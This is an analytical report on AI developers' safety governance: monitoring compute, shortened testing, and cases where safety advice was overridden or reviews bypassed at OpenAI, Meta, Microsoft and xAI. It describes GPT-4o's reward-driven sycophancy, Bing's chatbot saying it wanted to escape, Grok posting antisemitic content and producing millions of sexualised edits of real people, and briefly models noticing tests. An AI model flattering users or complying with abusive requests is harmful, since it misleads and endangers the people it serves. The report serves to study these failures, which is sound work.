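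Monitoring adds this percentage to the compute used by the work OpenAI monitors, whereas Superalignment was promised a share of all the compute the company had secured by a certain date. If monitored work used 30 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring would add 6, and if it used 5, monitoring would add 1. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted, so outsiders can't calculate the total.

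The money also pays for different work. Superalignment was supposed to find new ways of controlling future systems, while the monitors apply existing methods to models OpenAI has already built. A company could monitor everything it runs and still do no long-term safety research. The 2026 figure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI eventually kept its 2023 promise.

A surcharge to fund safety rises automatically when monitored work increases, so the safety team does not have to argue for more resources every quarter. But the company can still save compute by monitoring less. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and left some training and other runs with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI told a reporter that it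 would not pass the cost on to customers. It does not expect to make a profit before 2030, so it will have reason to keep looking for savings.

According to The Deep View, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring as part of the slowdown of August 2026. He gave no numbers. OpenAI also had to move its computing work into better protected environments before that work could resume, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

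### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the new model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said they lacked resources and the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be more cautious as its models improved.

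The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent the six months improving GPT-4 as well as testing it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions weren't very fair.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also dropped an earlier promise to test models fine-tuned for dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed the change. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow subject. Testing a fine-tuned model shows what the model could do in the hands of a determined expert, but it is slow because someone has to do the training first.

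Developers' best answer is that testing no longer takes as long. Once staff have written an automated test, they can run it on every later model, and a classifier built for one model may protect the next with only small changes. OpenAI also expects its models to do most of its security work soon, so that its defences improve along with the models. These are good reasons to expect shorter testing, and six months would be wasteful if most of the work were repeating old tests.

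Automated tests are best at finding problems people have already thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and discusses whether their results hold outside the test and whether models notice they are being tested. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and use, simulates how they would behave after release, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. People still have to interpret surprising results.

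OpenAI has also long relied on what it learns after release. In this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, it releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson objected that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Learning from users does little harm when a chatbot is too quick to refuse harmless questions, but when a model can break into computers, the first failure may do the kind of damage that testing should have prevented.

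### More releases, fewer staff-weeks

Releases have also come closer together. Robinson's 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years averaged one about every 15 weeks, close to the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues gave for major releases. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and planned the next version for the following month.

For example, a hypothetical safety team of twelve evaluators has 84 staff-weeks over a seven-week period. The team can spend all 84 on one model if that is the company's only release in the period, but four releases would get 21 each if the time were split equally.

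The loss is greater for the most valuable part of the work, which is looking for problems that nobody has anticipated. Suppose every release requires 15 staff-weeks of routine tasks, such as running the standard tests and writing the system card. The evaluators then have 69 staff-weeks left for this search if there is one release, but only six per model if there are four.

If automation cuts the routine work from 15 staff-weeks to five, each of the four models gets 16 staff-weeks of open-ended investigation, well above six but far below the original 69. If the four are small variations on one model, 16 may be enough, because most of what the evaluators learn about the first will apply to the rest. If each can do something new, the company would need 48 evaluators to give every model the original 84 staff-weeks, and it would have to hire and train the extra 36 before the releases began.

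A developer could also release fewer models. By early September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) wrote that the two companies seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable rival.

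## Releases and rules decided against safety advice

Safety staff with enough people, chips and time can find a serious problem and still fail to persuade anyone to act on it. An override is a decision taken against the known advice of the people responsible for safety. To count as one, a case has to meet four conditions:

- Someone responsible for safety objected.
- The person who made the decision knew about the objection.
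- The decision went the other way.
- The safeguard ended up different from what the objector had advised.

In the earlier example, biology evaluators find a flaw two days before a launch. If they ask for ten more days and the chief executive releases the model on Thursday with only the one-day filter, the chief executive has overridden them. If the evaluators themselves decide that the filter is good enough for now, the company has made a trade-off. The model is still flawed, but nobody has acted against safety advice. If the evaluators' manager never passes the finding on, the chief executive has not overridden anyone, because he or she never heard the warning. The problem is then the company's reporting line, which a more cautious chief executive would not fix.

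Overriding safety advice can also be the right decision. Safety staff are sometimes too cautious, and an executive may know about downsides to their advice that they do not see. A terrible outcome also does not prove that anyone overrode safety advice, since everyone involved may have agreed on the mistaken decision.

Critics have accused OpenAI and Meta of putting growth ahead of safety in the five decisions below. The evidence that the company overrode safety advice is much stronger for some decisions than for others.

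| Decision | Did safety staff object? | Did the decision-maker know? | Did the decision go the other way? | Did the safeguard differ from the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a flattering version of ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes, informally | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a few days |
| OpenAI plans erotic conversations for adults, October 2025 | Yes, one executive | Unclear | Yes | Not when the objection became public |
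| OpenAI does not report a violent user to the police, June 2025 | Yes, some staff | Yes | Yes, though accounts differ on who decided | Yes |
| Meta allows its chatbots romantic talk with minors, until August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI rewrites its rules on self-harm, 2024 and 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. Each update included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

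For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive acts.

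A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user feedback for the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

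OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new versions and comparing their reactions. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

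None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and too extravagant in its praise of users.

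OpenAI and three of its employees give different accounts of how specific this warning was. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But the employees said that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal test, in which case OpenAI had a clearer warning than its own review recorded.

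OpenAI acknowledges that it knew of the testers' doubts. It said it had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. Neither the company nor the reporters named who made the decision, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

The choice was easier to defend then than it is now, because test scores were good, real users preferred the model, and the evidence against it was a feeling among a few colleagues. But people tend to like flattery, so a test of what users like could not show whether the model was flattering them. Daily return visits were also a doubtful sign of quality. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month as they used ChatGPT, and those who used it most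 had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply use it more, but the finding was a reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a model was good for its users.

This was a mild override. The evidence of an objection is the weakest part of the case for calling it one, because nobody has reported that Model Behavior asked for a delay. The team also dealt with tone, which a company might not regard as a safety matter. However, OpenAI's behaviour rules already discouraged sycophancy, so the team was best placed to notice that the model no longer followed those rules.

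OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. It restored the previous version, GG, from late March, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on using a model that the chief executive considered too flattering. There is no report that staff objected to GG before its release, or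 to keeping it, so no safety advice is known to have been overridden.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. OpenAI had also promised to pay more attention to users' long-term satisfaction in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

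Under the new rules, a warning like Model Behavior's could stop a launch, but OpenAI did not specify who has the authority to stop it. In September 2026, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception, as one would expect if it had kept this promise.

### Sexual content and the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI's staff argued about emotional and sexual chatbots long before ChatGPT. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating artificial friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others considered the arrangement risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped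 working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would lift this restriction for adults who had verified their age. He wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" of earlier versions. OpenAI made the announcement before hearing from a new council of outside experts, which it planned to ask how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

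The commercial case was strong. Fortune (2025) cited a survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which companionship and therapy was the most common use. It also cited an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Elon Musk's company xAI already offered a sexualised character in its chatbot Grok.

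Anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", The Currency reported.

The order of events fits both the suspicion that OpenAI punished a critic and the company's own explanation, and outsiders cannot see the complaint or the investigation. Whichever account of the dismissal is true, the policy decision was an override if the people who made it knew of Beiermeister's objection and went ahead anyway.

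That is only partly established, because it is unclear from the reports whether Altman had heard the objection before the October announcement or Beiermeister raised it afterwards. The American Bazaar noted that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, also spoke to reporters about the feature, so the plan had support from at least two senior executives. When the Journal reported the dismissal, OpenAI had rejected an executive's advice about a safeguard but had not yet removed the safeguard, because adult mode was still unreleased.

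### The user OpenAI did not report to the police

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's automated review flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. The company closed the account but did not alert them. In February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, became the prime suspect in a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died and 27 were injured.

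The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting. The company said it had considered a referral in 2025, but the account's activity had not met its higher threshold for involving the police, which required an imminent threat.

Reporters agree that the employees debated the case but differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026), citing the Journal, wrote that the group itself decided against a referral. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarised the same Journal report, attributed the decision to management. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reported that some staff had recommended telling the police and that leadership had overruled them.

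If The Next Web is right, this was an override, and its consequences may have been far worse than those of the sycophancy release. If the employees settled the matter among themselves, some of them lost an argument with colleagues who had the same responsibilities, as routinely happens in any team that reviews difficult cases. OpenAI has not published a record of who made the final decision, which would settle the question.

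There are serious reasons to set a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose the company's reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year with equally violent conversations, and two of those users later attack someone. Reporting all of them might prevent both attacks, but it would also send the police to 998 people who would have harmed nobody, including novelists and people in a mental health crisis. Some users would stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts and lose any help it might have given them. On the other hand, OpenAI had already judged this user dangerous enough to ban, and a ban protects the company's product without preventing the user from attacking people.

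By late February 2026, OpenAI had changed its rules so that it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). This implies a lower threshold for referral, at least for conversations like these. OpenAI promised further steps after Canada's federal government raised concerns, and in April Altman apologised to the town in a letter.

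OpenAI denies that the law requires it to give such warnings. A woman has sued the company in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the courts agree, the company could raise its threshold again whenever it chose.

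### Meta's rules on chatbots and minors

In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training its AI products. Its rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay.

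Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesperson Andy Stone called the material on children "inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed it, The Decoder reported.

This failure differs from the sycophancy release, where the OpenAI staff closest to the problem had doubts but were overruled. At Meta, the people whose approval was supposed to catch a bad rule signed off on it. They may have missed a few lines in a very long document, or read them and agreed. The final document records only approval, so emails or meeting notes could still show that somebody objected to these passages.

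Senator Ed Markey warned Meta in a 2023 letter that chatbots without proper safeguards endangered users, especially minors, and urged the company to keep minors away from them. After that, Meta's leadership could hardly claim not to know about the general danger. But Markey was not part of Meta's safety function, so ignoring his letter did not amount to overriding the company's own safety advice.

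The pressure may have come before anyone wrote the rules. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious designs had seemed boring. Meta did not comment on Zuckerberg's role. Employees who know what the chief executive wants may write permissive rules without being told to, and may keep their doubts to themselves. Leadership would then have weakened the safeguard without overruling any objection.

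### The Raine family's claims about self-harm rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They later amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, TIME reported, so their lawyers must now prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the parents alleges that OpenAI twice loosened its written rules on self-harm. From July 2022, the rules required the model to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI published new rules under which the model should give users who bring up self-harm space to feel heard and "should not change or quit the conversation". The lawyers say that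 on 12 February 2025 the company took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and only told the model to take extra care. They argue that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged.

The published rules support part of this. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 placed self-harm in a section on risky situations and told the model never to change or quit a conversation about mental health. But it did not permit the model to provide methods of self-harm. The same section states that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and in its example of a user asking for painless methods, the correct answer is to decline, express sympathy and give a crisis line number.

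The lawyers also call the rules an unresolvable contradiction because the model had to keep talking without enabling self-harm. The example in the Model Spec shows that the model can do both by refusing the request and continuing the conversation. Many people would consider a flat refusal cruel to a teenager in distress. The 2022 wording may have covered only requests for harmful content, not every mention of suicidal feelings.

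The family's argument about the length of the conversations is stronger. A model that never ends a conversation will have longer ones, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training becomes less reliable as conversations grow. The complaint cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, which scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-message tests but 73.5% in dialogues of several turns. If ChatGPT gave Adam the instructions the family describes, OpenAI failed to enforce its written rule. The change of rules may have made that failure more likely by prolonging the conversations.

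OpenAI's systems also classified 377 of the messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm (Hill and Valentino-DeVries), so no one had the job of acting on what the classifier detected.

None of this establishes that anyone overrode safety advice on the rules. The lawyers do not identify any safety staff who objected to the rule changes. They do allege that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o in 2024, but that allegation concerns the launch, not the wording of the rules. The HH update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, since he died two weeks before its release, but GG was already in use by then.

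In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and said the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, along with what it called difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances. OpenAI did not discuss the rule changes in that statement. In court it also argued that Adam had broken ChatGPT's terms of use. TechSpot reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" and objected that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

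At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', so that the parties could deal with shared evidence and legal questions together (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group. The family's claims about the rules were still allegations then. The pretrial exchange of internal documents is probably the most likely way for the public to learn whether anyone at OpenAI argued against the new wording.

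### Who got the safeguards restored

Users got the fastest result: their complaints about HH, together with OpenAI's own monitoring, led the company to withdraw it within days. The visible flattery and the availability of the previous version helped. Users cannot see a referral threshold or an internal rulebook in the same way.

Press coverage was decisive in those cases. Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, and later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. The Journal made OpenAI's decision not to call the police widely known eight months later. Canada's government then pressed for more, which it could do only because it had learned of the decision.

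The lawsuits have brought changes without a verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published plans for better crisis support, including easier access to emergency services and ways to contact someone the user trusts. According to TechSpot, the suit also led OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. The date of the announcement is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the company may already have been working on some of these changes.

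Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe, and that they cite its models' sycophancy as a way of making users dependent. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model more than a year before the October suits, so the states' suits cannot have prompted that fix, though they could still lead to new obligations.

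Safety staff did most of the repair work, some of it before the lawsuits. In June 2025 Heidecke, then the head of safety systems, described his team's efforts to protect vulnerable users to colleagues. GPT-5, released early that August, flattered people less and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

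From a sample of conversations, Heidecke's team also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

But some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Public complaints had led OpenAI to remove HH in April, and now they were aimed at a safer model. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Customers can now choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

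## Safeguards changed or launched without review

A bypass is a release or change made without the safety review that the company's own rules or practice required. It differs from an override, in which safety staff give their advice and someone decides against it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the flawed biology model, an engineer switches off the new conversation filter on Friday night because customers are complaining, and tells nobody. The evaluators cannot object, because they do not know the filter is off.

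To show that a developer bypassed a review, one has to show that the review was due and did not happen. If no rule or habit called for a review, the fault lies in the rules, and staff can cause the same harm while following all of them.

### Why prompts and settings escape review

One employee with access to a chatbot's system prompt can change how it responds to millions of users within minutes, because rewriting the prompt doesn't require retraining the model. A new model takes many people months to build, and it is hard to release one without the safety staff noticing.

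The change in behaviour can be drastic. xAI's chatbot Grok has a companion character called Ani. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that Ani's instructions told the model to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration.

New models trigger most release reviews. Microsoft says it and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release. Editing a prompt does not make a model more capable, so it would not trigger such a review. OpenAI's own framework also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, but somebody has to decide that a change is significant.

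Earlier test results may also stop applying. Anthropic's published scores on conversations about suicide come from models without a system prompt, so they do not show how the same models would behave with a badly written one. Similarly, if a company changes a product setting to open an image editor to all its users instead of a few, many more people can misuse it, even though the model is unchanged.

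### Bing's early test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India. It did not get the board's clearance or tell the users, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

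Microsoft bypassed the joint board's review when it ran the test. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, so Microsoft also rejected advice, though from a business partner and not from its own safety staff.

Microsoft's account changed. In a thread that began on 23 November 2022, users complained that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was "misbehaving". When Futurism asked about it for *Beta Busted* in February 2023, Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on "earlier models", which it had been testing for more than a year. Microsoft later denied the reports about the India test and then confirmed them, according to Madhyamam. The 2023 statement may have been true of most of Sydney's history, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that Microsoft had tried an unreleased model on the public.

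Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. He also told them that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Directors cannot reverse a decision they don't know about, and when a review is skipped, there is no report for them to request.

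The harm in India may have been slight, though nobody has published a measurement of it. The bigger loss was probably an early warning, because a board that had reviewed the Indian test might have asked for users' complaints roughly three months before Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. Within weeks of the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape (Fortune, 2023).

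Before the February launch, OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly because the inaccurate and strange answers might take time to reduce, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft released the product anyway, then limited the chatbot's replies.

### Grok's prompt in May 2025

Grok replies to users who tag its public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited that account's system prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

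xAI had a review process for prompt changes and admitted that it "was circumvented in this incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Evidently, staff were expected to follow the process but the software did not enforce it.

xAI did not say what happened to the people involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. It did not name them either, so outsiders cannot tell whether a junior engineer had too much access or a senior person ignored the rules. The Decoder reported that xAI had blamed a similar incident in February 2025 on a former OpenAI employee. Two such changes in about three months suggest that the weakness lay in the permissions more than in one person's conduct.

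xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised three further measures. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it would stop individual employees from changing them without review, and it would set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

The company's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Washington Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may not have been responsible for checking prompt edits. A small group of senior leaders was responsible for other key parts of product safety and the model's behaviour.

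### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI had told it in its public instructions over the 4 July holiday weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

xAI blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, it updated code that feeds instructions to the bot, and the update brought back old lines that staff had meant to retire. These affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and they were live for 16 hours, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One line read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Another told the bot to understand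 the tone and context of a post. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok answered in kind.

The two explanations are compatible, since the holiday edit and the old lines pushed the model in the same direction. In either case the underlying model stayed the same. The change was to text that people with access to the prompt or the code around it could edit.

It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the two changes under the rules xAI had promised in May. If someone did, they missed the danger, and if nobody did, xAI broke its promise within eight weeks. The promised monitoring team either did not yet exist or took 16 hours to act on posts that were public and easy to recognise.

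xAI paused Grok's replies on X, removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it. It also published the new prompt. Poland took its complaint to the European Commission after Grok insulted Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, Maginative (2025) reported. Press accounts of the episode relied on examples, so the number of hateful posts is not known.

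### Image editing on X, December 2025 to January 2026

The next failure was much larger and involved a product setting. In December 2025, xAI added its image-editing tools to X, letting anyone with an account have Grok alter a photo. Users could reply to a stranger's picture with a request, and Grok would post the result publicly.

Grok's refusals were already weak before the December launch. xAI had advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed the model's output, to avoid teaching it to make more. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped this precaution, two people told the Post. One person who worked with the image generator estimated that, from the spring, it complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. The launch therefore gave everybody on X a model with few limits and made each result a public post. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain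 in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser used to need a special tool, a photo of the victim, a private place to make the fake and a separate site to spread it, but that one reply on X now did all of this.

X's own filters were of little help because they detected child sexual abuse images mainly by matching them against a database of known images, which would not include newly edited ones.

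On 31 December Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 4.4 million images over the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, had already analysed images from the last week of the year for the research group AI Forensics. Fontana and colleagues studied the problems that remained after X restricted the tool.

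| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexual poses, revealing clothes (including swimwear) or suggestive fluids, for anyone | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
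| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images, 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The first three figures do not show whether the people pictured had consented. A user who asked for a picture of themselves on a beach could have added to CCDH's total. But so many women complained about altered photos that much of the material was certainly abusive.

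CCDH's figure for children is also an estimate. In its sample, the group found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or about 0.5%, and it applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made to get about 23,000. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these images as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The evidence doesn't support that claim, because the true number could be lower and CCDH's definition of sexualised was broader than those in most criminal laws.

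### X's restrictions and the regulators

xAI's first response to the press was "legacy media lies", according to Salvaggio (2026). Many people read an apology from Grok, but the chatbot had written it at a user's request and xAI had not posted it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out.

On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it stopped the Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Grok then did not fulfil most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. People could also still make sexual images in private on Grok's app and website.

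The results from February and March suggest the fix was too narrow. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to flag 2,643 suspicious conversations, and a person checked them all and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so consent was possible. Requests to replace clothes with swimwear made up only 5.2% of the confirmed cases. Far more users asked for something more revealing, a costume or transparent fabric, often in several small steps that each look harmless alone.

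The 3% and CCDH's 65% cannot be compared to show how far the problem shrank, because the definitions differ so much. The later study also missed private use and any image that had disappeared before the researchers could retrieve it. In that study, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could have stopped many of them by closing a few accounts, although the owners could then have opened new ones.

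Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January, and the European Commission followed. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and the company changed its systems. By mid-October Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites Reuters' findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said they did not consent.

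The European investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, in the week an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low-risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it.

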